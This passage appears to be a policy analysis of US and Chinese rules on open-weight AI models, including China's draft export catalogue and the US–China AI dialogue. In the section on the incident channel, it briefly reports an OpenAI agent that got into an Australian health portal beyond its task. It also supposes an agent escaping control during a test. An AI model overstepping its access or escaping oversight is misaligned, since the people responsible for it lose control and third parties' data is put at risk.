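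Rules for hosts would reach further than the DeepSeek order, because many businesses use open models through a cloud company, but they would not affect someone who runs a copy at home or on a foreign server. By early December there was no public sign that the administration had adopted them.

### The July letter and the lobbying around it

After Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, officials accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5, and proposals for restrictions multiplied. Moonshot denied the accusation. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thought Fable had probably come out too late to influence K3 much. Fable had been available for only a few days before the June order took it offline until 1 July.

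In response, 179 AI companies wrote to the administration, and OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon later joined them. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that they wanted American developers to keep using open models that the rest of the world can already download, subject to "proportionate safeguards". They mainly argued that open models are valuable, and said less about Chinese ones.

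The signatories had commercial reasons to sign. Cloud companies earn money by hosting open models, and smaller companies want an alternative to OpenAI and Anthropic. The opposite position can be just as profitable. According to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*, The New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying for limits on Chinese open models, which put pressure on the two companies' prices. OpenAI had signed the letter, but Anthropic had not. If the report is right, OpenAI's signature does not reliably show what it wanted from the government.

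Anthropic publicly opposes a blanket ban on open weights, but wants to stop companies based in authoritarian states from distilling American models. It also supports compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Just Security suspects that the distillation policy would ban Chinese competitors on unproven accusations while sparing other open models. It thinks companies alleging intellectual property theft should go to the US International Trade Commission, which can exclude infringing products from the market.

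### Deterrence without a ban

Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, predicted that the government might not need a ban. "You just create enough regulatory risk that every regulated enterprise backs off," he wrote. A bank that feared a future rule or questions from its regulator would choose another model even though the Chinese one was legal. Ball added that too much regulatory risk would lead the large cloud companies to drop Chinese models, and start-ups would then turn to less reputable hosts.

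Events since July partly fit this prediction. Officials have issued warnings, excluded one developer from civilian agencies and questioned companies in public, while Amazon has continued to expand what it offers. Mint reports that Cursor plans to explore phasing out Chinese models, which also fits, but the company had been under investigation for months and had Grok as an alternative. On OpenRouter, the leading Chinese models still handled about half of all traffic in late November. But its price-conscious developers may be the last to respond to such pressure, and a bank's decision not to adopt Kimi would not appear in its figures.

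Deterrence by uncertainty is poorly targeted as a safety policy. It discourages companies with lawyers and security teams, such as DoorDash, from using Chinese models, but has no effect on a criminal who has downloaded one. It also gives Chinese developers little reason to improve their safeguards, because there is no published standard for a safer model to meet.

### Testing by capability instead of nationality

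Just Security proposes a standard that would require every sufficiently capable model, American or Chinese, open or closed, to pass tests of whether it can help with cyberattacks, help with biological weapons or escape human control. A model that failed could not enter the American market, and regulators could withdraw one if later tests revealed a new danger. Proposals differ on who would do the testing. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, suggests an industry body under government supervision, while a bill called the Great American AI Act would have CAISI oversee a network of approved auditors.

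Beijing would find it hard to object to the principle, because China already screens AI models, though for political content, before developers may offer them to the public. A Chinese company that wanted American customers would also have a commercial reason to fix dangerous behaviour in its models before release. Just Security describes rules that apply only to Chinese open models as protectionism presented as a safety measure.

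Supporters of restrictions by nationality reply that a developer's nationality matters even when its model passes every test, because tests can miss hidden triggers and Beijing can demand a Chinese developer's help. In Smalley's report, Mark Montgomery worries about American companies' dependence on cheap Chinese models, which a safety test would not reduce. The risk of hidden triggers is a good reason to keep Chinese models out of the most sensitive systems, but not out of a restaurant's booking system.

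The House committees add that someone can remove GLM-5.3's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. This is a problem for the Just Security proposal whichever country a model comes from. Auditors who test an open model with its safeguards in place will underestimate what an attacker can do with it. If they remove the safeguards first, a model as good at hacking as GLM-5.3 might well fail, and so would an equally capable one from Nvidia or Meta.

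A strict test would therefore limit the capability of the open models that American companies could use. The companies that signed the July letter might accept such a limit as a "proportionate safeguard", but it would restrict American open models as well as Chinese ones. If a model had already been published abroad before it failed the test, American clouds would have to remove it, but anyone who had downloaded it would still have a copy.

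## How Beijing promotes open weights and plans to restrict the most advanced

In July 2026, President Xi Jinping told an AI conference in Shanghai to encourage open source. Three months later, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on the most advanced Chinese AI models, including their weights. The draft would still let developers publish weights, usually with little delay. But it would also let Beijing legally stop a Chinese open-weight model before release, which Washington cannot do.

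### What Beijing gains from open weights

Beijing supports open weights partly because China is short of advanced chips. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, an article for the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, Cheung and Wang (2026) describe open release as a hedge against the chip controls. They cite DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who reportedly told investors in May that China has only 5% of America's computing power, which puts it two years behind. Open release helps China because developers elsewhere can improve its models on their own hardware.

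Open weights also help Chinese chipmakers. Nvidia's advantage rests partly on CUDA, the software that most AI developers use to program its chips. When a developer publishes its weights, engineers at Huawei or a smaller Chinese company can adjust their software until the model runs well on their chips. Liang said that Chinese products were "rapidly dismantling" CUDA's advantage, but also that it took four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia and that production was limited. DeepSeek could give Huawei the weights privately, but publishing them lets every chipmaker do the same work without asking.

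Some Chinese developers now train on Huawei chips as well. China Telecom, a state-owned carrier, used 8,192 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips for the main training of its open-weight Xing4.1-Preview, according to a Hong Kong technology report, unwire.hk's *中國電信用華為晶片預訓練 Xing4.1-Preview 動用 8,192 顆* (2026). The model has 285 billion parameters, about a tenth as many as Kimi K3, so it doesn't show that Huawei's chips can train the largest models.

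A third motive is influence abroad. Zhang Huibin, a law professor in Chongqing, argues that countries given high-performing models as a "digital public good" will "naturally accept" the technical standards and rules that come with them. Singapore's national AI programme has built a model on Alibaba's Qwen, so at least one foreign government is willing to use Chinese weights. But this isn't evidence that Singapore has accepted any Chinese rules, since a permissive licence imposes very few conditions.

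Cheung and Wang add a domestic motive. A Chinese ministry, bank or army unit that has a model's weights can run it offline on secret data, and no foreign company can cut off its access. Washington's order on Anthropic's models in June must have made that more attractive. But Beijing could get the same benefit by having developers deliver private copies to the users it cares about, so this is a better argument for having Chinese models than for releasing their weights publicly.

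The companies also have their own reasons for opening or closing their models. Z.ai kept its flagship closed in 2024, and its head of product, Li Zixuan, says the success of DeepSeek's R1 changed the leadership's mind. Li also doubts that a Chinese company could enter the American market without openness, because "people just don't accept your API". Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Alibaba kept its strongest Qwen 3.6 model closed, probably for business reasons, but returned to publishing the weights of its largest models with Qwen 3.8. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed. Open releases could therefore become rarer without any order from Beijing.

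### Xi's speech and the World AI Cooperation Organization

On 17 July, the day after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, Xi told the World AI Conference to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", The Wire China reports. Many people abroad took this as a promise that open-weight releases would continue.

Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, thinks observers have read too much into Xi's speech. Xi offered four views on AI. In the first he called for openness and shared benefit, but in the second he called for awareness of risks and for keeping AI secure and controllable. He closed the speech by calling for better measures against loss of control. The Chinese phrase he used for open source dates from a 2017 government plan, written before anyone had built a large language model, and covers the sharing of technology in general. Webster concludes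 that Beijing wants both openness and control and had not yet decided how to balance them.

At the same conference, 29 countries became founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which is based in Shanghai and aims to narrow the "intelligence gap" between rich and developing countries. Cheung and Wang compare it with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which Beijing set up a decade earlier to finance development before others offered an alternative. The comparison is helpful on strategy but less so on what members receive, since anyone can download Kimi K3, even in non-member countries, whereas a bank can refuse a loan.

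Membership would be worth more if Beijing restricted its strongest models, because it could then offer members easier access to them. The commerce ministry has since promised "more convenience and support" for technology exports that members need for training, sharing technology and making rules together.

### From private meetings to a tiered system

Chinese officials were already discussing limits when Xi spoke. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report of 8 July, describes meetings over the previous month between the commerce ministry and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Two of Reuters' three unnamed sources said the participants had discussed limits on the most advanced models, both closed and open. One said officials had also raised the idea of making any leak or theft of AI technology an offence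 under national security law and restricting who could fund Chinese AI start-ups.

These ideas followed other steps to keep AI companies and technology in China. In April, the state planning agency ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a start-up founded in China. Two of the sources also said officials were deeply worried that Washington might use Anthropic's Mythos against Chinese software. Beijing therefore has a reason to want a Chinese equivalent, but it is less clear how restricting Chinese exports would protect Chinese systems from an American model.

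Chinese lawyers had meanwhile been working out how limits might work in practice. At a roundtable held by the Supreme People's Court in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers. Developers would file a notice with the authorities for basic open-source technology. Strategic and frontier technology would be subject to a security assessment and export controls. Core technology that bears on national security would normally stay unpublished or be open only to a tightly controlled group. By late July, the state broadcaster's commentary account 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian) was explaining the same logic to a general audience.

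Chen's tiers do not define "frontier" or "core" models. Another scholar, Huang Li, proposes a more concrete test, a list of models that developers may not publish. It would cover any model whose weights could help someone work out how to make biological or chemical weapons, or whose published parameters could be used to find vulnerabilities in computer systems. Read literally, the second condition would have barred developers from publishing GLM-5.3.

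A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang in July that publishing weights changes little, because most people lack the computing power to threaten China's security and the United States already has stronger models. The argument may hold for attacks that need thousands of chips, but it looks weaker after GLM-5.3-Flash built a cheap Chrome exploit in Anthropic's tests.

### The draft catalogue of 16 October

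China has long kept a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. Two ministries now propose to add 40 entries to it, of which 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and five biomedicine. The state news agency Xinhua published the full announcement on its website (新华网, *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见*, 2026). The public could comment from 16 October to 15 November.

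The thresholds are in an annex, which two law firms have summarised. JT&N's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a Chinese law firm's guide for AI companies, counts six AI entries that are bans and 17 that require a licence. The bans cover models that are trained on "core data", the most sensitive legal class of Chinese data, and offered as a service. They also cover high-performing AI agents built for the military, central government systems or critical infrastructure, and certain tools that generate malicious code and hide it from security software.

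The entry that matters most for open weights is one of those requiring a licence. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), by an international law firm, lists three tests for a controlled model:

- its training used at least 10^26 arithmetic operations;
- it has at least two trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the global top ten for certain capabilities at the time of export.

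JT&N explains that meeting any one of the tests may be enough, and Akin also joins them with "or". A model that meets none of them may still need a licence under another entry, for example if its developer trained it on "important data", a less sensitive class than core data. That entry exempts models if important data make up no more than 0.1% of their training material and the developer meets several safety conditions. It also exempts important data that anyone can lawfully obtain.

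If a model meets a test, the control covers its finished weights. JT&N's list also includes important checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code, the model's design, and methods for making training and inference more efficient. A Chinese developer could therefore need a licence to explain an unpublished training method to a foreign partner, even if it never sent the partner a model.

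Since 16 October, the ministries have required companies to register before exporting any technology on the proposed list. Companies must judge for themselves whether their technology is on it. When they register, they give officials the names of the exporter and the recipient, the destination, the intended use and the expected price. Registration is not a licence, and the requirement will end when the revised catalogue takes effect. By early December there was no public sign of a final version, so the bans and licences remained proposals.

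### When publishing weights counts as an export

Under the commerce ministry's general rule, moving restricted technology from China to somewhere abroad counts as an export. In the Xinhua report *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, 谢 and 黄 (2026) quote the ministry's spokesperson on how this rule applies to AI models. The spokesperson's answers and JT&N's analysis together give the following results for a model that meets one of the three tests.

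| How the model reaches users abroad | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Through a website, app or programming interface | Outside the controls |
| As a light version on the user's own device | Outside the controls |
| By download, if the weights are already public | Outside the controls |
| By publication of the weights for the first time | An export, with an automatic licence |
| From the developer's own cloud abroad | An export, which can get an automatic licence |
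| By private delivery of the weights to a foreign customer | An export that normally needs a full licence |

Publishing a model for the first time counts as an export, because the spokesperson lists "open-sourcing" among the technology exports that would get automatic licences. In most cases, these licences would let a company export as soon as it had filed. The exclusion for public technology covers only technology that has already been published, so it protects someone who downloaded a model last year, but a developer would still have to file for the next one.

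The automatic licence applies only to technology in the restricted group. Publishing a model trained on core data would break the ban. Once the weights were online, however, the exclusion for public technology would cover them. Beijing could then punish the company, but it would be no more able than Washington to recall the weights.

玉渊谭天's *中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026) reported within a week of the announcement that DeepSeek and MiniMax, in the first test of the system, had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing. 玉渊谭天 belongs to the state broadcaster, which had a reason to calm the companies' customers, and the report doesn't identify the models. Still, it is the best available evidence that officials expect developers to register open releases but don't intend to block them.

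Foreign cloud companies may have more difficulty. In Shivam (2026), *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute warns that the new requirements could delay or prevent partnerships with global cloud providers to offer the strongest open models. A cloud company that got the weights before publication, so it could offer the model on release day, would be receiving a private delivery. It could avoid that by waiting to download the published weights. Colville also finds it unclear how "immediate clearance" would work in practice. Much depends on whether the ministry can refuse an automatic licence or withdraw the arrangement for a particular model, and the ministry addresses neither question in its published answers.

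### Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3

Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, easily meets the size test. K3 itself is outside the controls because Moonshot has already published its weights, but a successor of the same size would need an automatic licence under the proposed rules. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 would probably be in the same position. *10万亿参数大模型，注定要被关进笼子里*, a column on the Chinese business site 钛媒体, puts Qwen 3.8 at 3.5 trillion parameters, but this figure needs confirmation because the column also attributes Anthropic's Mythos 5 to OpenAI.

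GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, well under half the threshold, so the size test would not cover it, even though its hacking ability led Z.ai to delay releasing its weights. It could still meet the ranking test if cyber skill is one of the capabilities that count. A separate entry requires a licence for AI-assisted vulnerability discovery above certain benchmarks, and such discovery is one of GLM-5.3's main uses. If officials decided that the model also met the thresholds in the malicious-code entry, exporting it would be banned altogether. That entry seems meant for specialised attack tools, and it is unclear whether it would cover a general model that can write a complete exploit.

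DeepSeek V4 Pro would meet the size test only if it had about three times as many parameters as R1, which has 671 billion. It probably wouldn't meet the ranking test on overall ability, because it is about eight months behind the best American models, but it might rank in the top ten for a particular skill. Like the other two models, it is already public, so whether it meets these tests matters mainly for V5.

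The computing test is unlikely to catch many Chinese models soon. By Luong's figures, Qwen3-Max used less than a sixth of the threshold. At six operations per weight per token, a model that used 50 billion weights at a time would reach it after

10^26 ÷ (6 × 5 × 10^10) ≈ 3.3 × 10^14 tokens,

or about nine times as much text as Alibaba used for Qwen3-Max. The parameter test counts every weight, including those a model leaves idle on a given token, so it will usually catch a very large Chinese model first.

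The ranking test has different problems. A model's rank depends on its competitors, so a model might need a licence in July but not in December, after ten better ones have appeared. The top-ranked models would always need a licence, however harmless they were. A developer also can't be sure of a model's rank until others have tested it. Moonshot could have known K3's rank before publishing the weights, because it first offered the model as a service for 11 days, but a company that published the weights on the first day would have to guess.

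### Safety measure or protection of national assets

The commerce ministry's first reason for the AI entries is safety. In its full answers, reproduced in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), the ministry warns that AI tools for generating malicious code could harm both China and "the common security of humanity" if non-state actors obtained them. It also wants to keep AI under human control. Several entries match these concerns, including those on malicious code and vulnerability discovery. In biomedicine, the ministries propose to ban exports of techniques that make microbes more dangerous.

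Other parts of the proposal don't fit the aim of preventing catastrophic misuse well. Solar cells, memory chips and software for translating China's minority languages have little to do with it. None of the three model tests measures danger, and a developer could apparently get an automatic licence without showing that its model refuses harmful requests. The ministry also plans to remove technologies from the catalogue when they are no longer advanced. That makes sense for protecting a commercial lead, but a model that can break into a hospital's network is still dangerous after a better one appears.

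Many commentators see the draft as a way to protect national assets. Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) say that China used to import most of its technology and now exports it too, so it needs to prevent "the outflow of core technologies". In Taiwan, 聯合新聞網's *陸收緊AI大模型技術出口 反擊美國封鎖人工智慧晶片* presents the proposal as a counter-attack against the American blockade on AI chips. The ministry denies that the draft is aimed at any country. Earlier steps, such as the order on Manus and the talk of restricting investors, support the national-assets reading more than the safety one, as does the duty to register when a foreign buyer takes control of a listed technology.

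But a government whose main aim was to keep its best technology at home would hardly give automatic licences to companies that want to give it away worldwide. The licences also fit poorly with the safety reading, because open release is the one form of export that puts a model in the hands of criminals. They are easier to explain if Beijing still values open release for the reasons it did in July, and wants the power to restrict it if needed. The draft would stop a foreign company from quietly buying a Chinese laboratory or its unpublished methods, let most open releases continue, and give officials advance notice of each important one.

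玉渊谭天 defends the draft as a way of drawing boundaries, and points out that the ministry's answers dealt more with what it would leave alone than with what it would control. The account contrasts this with American policy, which it says divides the world into camps and treats countries differently according to how Washington regards them. But the ministry also promised easier terms to members of the organization in Shanghai, which makes the contrast less convincing.

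The two readings also overlap more in Chinese than in English because, as Webster notes, Mandarin generally uses one word for both "safety" and "security". An official who speaks of keeping AI safe may be thinking of pandemics, foreign spying and the loss of commercial secrets together.

### What might lead Beijing to refuse a release

Webster wrote before the draft appeared, but his account of what might worry Chinese officials helps predict how they would use the power. He doubts that they fear dissidents with AI models, because the best models need expensive hardware and anyone trying to reach a large audience in China has to pass identity checks on closely monitored platforms. A cyberattack is more likely to prompt them to act. If criminals used a Chinese model to cause a disaster, it could damage Chinese systems as well as China's reputation, and Webster points to the recriminations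 over Covid.

Even then, officials would have to believe that the model had made the attack possible. An attacker also needs skill, computing power and a motive, and China already faces capable foreign hackers. A demonstration that a model could help create a new pathogen might be more frightening, but Beijing could respond by requiring developers to filter training data rather than to keep the weights private.

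Webster suggests that officials may also be waiting to see what happens with American models. If the best Chinese models are about six months behind, any new danger should appear in an American model first, leaving time to stop a Chinese release. This approach would depend on the lag, and GLM-5.3 reached some of Mythos Preview's abilities after only about four months. American companies may also hide or miss a danger until the equivalent Chinese model is public.

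### Controls on both sides

The two governments have some similar rules. Neither would restrict weights that are already public, and China's threshold of 10^26 operations is the one Washington used for closed models in January 2025. Both also treat hacking ability as a matter of national security, as the US order on Anthropic's models showed. Officials in both capitals now have to decide which models are too dangerous to send abroad, and they could learn from how their counterparts decide. China's commerce ministry has offered talks with other countries on the risks of AI spreading and escaping control.

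Requiring developers to file before a release may be the most useful common ground between the US and China. Until October, a Chinese developer could publish a dangerous model without telling anyone. If developers have to file first, Beijing will know about important releases in advance, which any US–China agreement on advance notice would require. But an automatic licence leaves no time for software fixes, so Beijing would first have to replace it with a waiting period for models with strong cyber capabilities.

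The same rules could also make joint work harder. A Chinese institute might need an export licence to show American testers an unpublished method of finding vulnerabilities. A developer might also need one to let a foreign institute examine its weights before release, though it could offer access through a programming interface without a licence. American officials have similar reasons to withhold their best methods, so a shared view that a technology is dangerous could lead each government to keep it from the other.

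Beijing and Washington are also moving in opposite directions on computing abroad. The Chinese draft offers automatic licences to companies that build and run their own data centres overseas. A month later, Washington issued its rule against getting round the chip controls "through remote computing arrangements" (Commerce Department, quoted in The Vanguard USA). Beijing may well see a licence for a valuable model as something to trade for chips. That kind of linkage has already spoiled one round of safety talks.

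A real restriction on open release would remove some of what the two governments disagree about. Criminals would have to wait longer for stronger models, and American companies would have fewer new Chinese models to depend on. But American testers could no longer examine China's best model without permission, just as Chinese testers can't examine Mythos.

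## What the two governments have agreed while the dispute went on

Presidents Trump and Xi met in May, September and November 2026. At the first two meetings they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. In the same months, Washington threatened to sanction Chinese developers and tightened its chip controls, and Beijing drafted controls on its own best models. These events are a rough test of whether the two governments can cooperate on safety while they fight over technology, as the Brookings agenda assumes.

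### From Beijing to Washington

The presidents met in Beijing on 14 and 15 May and agreed to start an AI dialogue. Xiao thinks this was significant because the two governments had held no official talks on AI for two years. But the White House fact sheet on the summit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers aircraft, beef, poultry and rare earths and doesn't mention AI. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) concludes that the summit produced few major new deals.

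Four months later, the AI talks began as part of a round of trade negotiations. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September, and their teams also discussed AI, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry soon described the discussion as the first AI dialogue. Bessent said the United States had proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security.

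Xi then paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. On the second day, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. A few hours later, Xi spoke beside Trump of a responsibility to keep AI under human control. By the end of the visit, they had agreed on the dialogue and the incident channel.

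### The two September texts

The American text is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), published late on 25 September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) reproduces in full the list that the Chinese government published the next day. The AI passages in the two texts are almost the same, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes them together.

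| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for "AI incidents" |
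| Open-weight models | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The White House said both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that Beijing said only that it "respects the US side's wording". The difference would matter if an official later argued that an ordinary open-weight model isn't "super intelligence" and so falls outside the communication channel for AI incidents.

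In these texts, the governments promise to exchange views and set up a means of communication. They don't promise to test any model, delay any release or limit any capability. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication, but Xinhua lists this separately and doesn't connect it with AI.

Bessent has described a fuller agenda than either government has put in writing. According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, he said the talks could cover autonomous agents that nobody can control, and the spread of cyber or biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. The second topic could include open-weight models, although he didn't name them.

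### Shenzhen and the November exchange

On 10 November, Bessent said the presidents' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of the technology. China's public summary had not listed these subjects. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that a week later the governments had still not announced a date for the promised exchange.

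The presidents met for about an hour on 19 November. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI. Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control. The account doesn't mention the dialogue, the incident channel or model testing.

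Trump went further the next day, telling reporters that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". This was a change from two months earlier, when he had wanted to leave AI alone. But he gave no details of the guardrails or of when the two sides would negotiate them, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026).

It is unclear whether the dialogue itself took place in November. Neither government seems to have announced a separate session by early December. They may count the presidents' conversation, or talks between officials around it, as the promised exchange, and Bessent's speech suggests they do. If officials held a session in private, its agenda and results are not public.

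The presidents set up the Board of Trade in May to manage trade in non-sensitive goods. China's commerce ministry announced that the board had held its first meeting by video on 13 November and that its farm-trade group would meet soon, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

The only follow-up to appear in early December was domestic. On 3 December, American officials met the six American companies that had signed the administration's voluntary AI accord, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. No Chinese developer took part. The six companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month to monitor the safety of their models, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

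### The understanding on military decisions

Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that both sides had agreed in Shenzhen that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", The Straits Times reports. This is the most specific commitment from the talks, but it rests on his word, since no written statement released afterwards included it, according to VOA. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions human control of AI in general but not military systems, as the Czech site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out.

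President Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that people must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers many more operations, which makes its terms harder to apply. A commander could be "involved" by approving a whole campaign or by confirming each strike, and Bessent didn't explain which he meant. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

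Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's military wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. He thinks that without clear limits on which decisions people must make, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. An officer who approves every recommendation within seconds is involved in the decision but isn't much of a safeguard, and an outside observer would find it very hard to tell this officer from one who had thought about the choice.

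Even if the understanding were precise, it would reveal little about the prospects for open-weight models, because it would apply to any model a military used, wherever the weights came from, and would not restrict what developers publish.

### What the incident channel leaves undefined

The governments have not published a threshold for using the incident channel. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it is also unclear what each side would tell the other. The OpenAI agent that got into an Australian health statistics portal in June shows why a threshold is hard to set. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records, and the portal belonged to a third country. Officials might disagree about whether that was too minor to report or an early sign of agents escaping control.

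EconoTimes reports that public statements also don't identify who would staff the channel. Trade and finance officials lead the dialogue, but they would need engineers to interpret a report of an attack. Xiao calls this an "expertise-authority gap", because companies and universities have much of the knowledge about advanced AI but governments have the power to act in a crisis. Xiao suggests starting with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies.

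It is also unclear what should happen after an alert. The government receiving it might have to reply, keep the information secret or help with an investigation. Secrecy may matter most for getting either side to use the channel, since Beijing would be unlikely to report a fault that Washington could use to justify a ban.

Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, compares the channel with the crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow during the Cold War. He worries that without shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond, one government could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

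### An attack with a downloaded model

Bessent said each government would use the channel to quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models. This arrangement suits models that their developers run. If an OpenAI agent escaped during a test, for example, OpenAI could find out from its own records and tell Washington, which could tell Beijing.

Suppose criminals in a third country download GLM-5.3, run it on rented servers and use it to shut down a group of American hospitals. Z.ai would have no record of the attack, so Beijing would have nothing to report. American investigators would probably learn of the attack first, but they might not know which model the criminals had used. In the South Korean case, CrowdStrike could identify the models largely because the attacker had left a folder open to view.

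The criminals might also have modified the model. China reviews models before release, but its current rules don't cover changes that other people make afterwards, according to a Reuters report carried by CTV News. Beijing could argue that it was no longer responsible for a modified copy held abroad, and Washington could say the same about a modified copy of OpenAI's gpt-oss.

If Washington did raise the attack through the channel, Beijing couldn't switch the model off, but it could order a Chinese cloud company to shut down any servers involved, look for suspects in China, or ask Z.ai's engineers how to recognise the model's activity. It could also deny that the Chinese state was behind the attack. The denial would be worth little without evidence, but server records might keep American officials from treating a crime as an act of war. Sharing such evidence may be the channel's best use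 for open-weight models, and it addresses the danger LaRoche describes.

The South Korean breaches also show why sorting incidents by the nationality of the model would work badly. The attacker combined Chinese and American products, and the victims were in a country that has no part in the channel. A more practical rule would have whichever government discovered a serious AI-assisted attack alert the other if the servers, suspects or targets were in the other's territory, whoever had made the model.

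Even a well-designed incident channel would be used only after a dangerous model was public. Neither September text provides for advance notice of a release. Bessent's proposed exchange on pre-release testing comes closer, but sharing testing methods wouldn't oblige anyone to give notice of a particular model.

### Whether the talks depend on the dispute

The best evidence that the two governments can keep AI safety separate from the dispute comes from Shenzhen. Washington filed its new rule on rented chips on 16 November. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), yet three days later Xi met Trump and called for more coordination on AI safety. Trump announced the joint guardrails in the same briefing where he said he wanted China to get only "older chips" and would accept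 selling it none.

The September agreement also suggests that AI talks can be kept separate from the dispute over chips. Xi came to Washington wanting looser controls on advanced chips (The Korea Times, *Trump hails 'truly great friendship' with Xi*, 2026), but none of the eight items on the Chinese list grants them. Beijing therefore seems to have accepted the AI dialogue without a public concession on chips. At Geneva in 2024, by contrast, the Chinese delegation mainly wanted to discuss export controls.

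However, the Shenzhen meeting was an easy test. Xi was hosting a regional summit there that had been scheduled long before the chip rule, and cancelling his meeting with Trump would have disrupted it. The two leaders also discussed trade, Taiwan and Iran, so they would probably have met even without an AI dialogue. A better test is whether technical officials kept meeting after 16 November, but there is no public evidence either way.

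The first evidence that the dispute and the talks are linked comes from the summer, when American officials accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 and Bessent threatened sanctions. Analysts told Reuters that the threats could derail the planned dialogue, according to CTV News. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, said Chinese retaliation might "scuttle" both the dialogue and the September summit, depending on how many companies Washington targeted and how severely.

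Both went ahead, but this did not really test Triolo's warning. The threatened sanctions had not been imposed by the time of the summit, and the administration had held back from blacklisting DeepSeek to avoid friction with Beijing. The talks can depend on the dispute and still survive if American officials shelve some measures to protect the relationship. Beijing gains from this arrangement without having to threaten to leave the talks.

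Three weeks before the September summit, Xiao wrote that restrictions by one country encourage more by the other. Washington had restricted imports of advanced Chinese humanoid robots and internet-connected power inverters on cybersecurity grounds. China's national vulnerability database had reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then banned its staff from using Claude. Xiao feared that a cycle of such measures would undermine the dialogue.

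A Chinese institute has an obvious interest in asking for fewer American restrictions, but Xiao also criticises Beijing for failing to set out a clear agenda of its own. Events since then partly support the warning. In October, China proposed its export controls on AI models, and Washington's order removing DeepSeek from civilian agencies became public. The chip rule followed in November, and an Alibaba subsidiary was blacklisted that month, four days after the Shenzhen meeting. Even so, neither government publicly withdrew from the dialogue.

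The way the governments organised the dialogue also ties it to the dispute. According to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, China's commerce ministry says the dialogue belongs to the economic and trade consultation mechanism, under He and Bessent, and counts the AI agreement among the results of that round of trade talks. The same round covered tariffs, and the American fact sheet, reprinted in part in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), also lists rare earth shortages among the subjects the two countries are working on.

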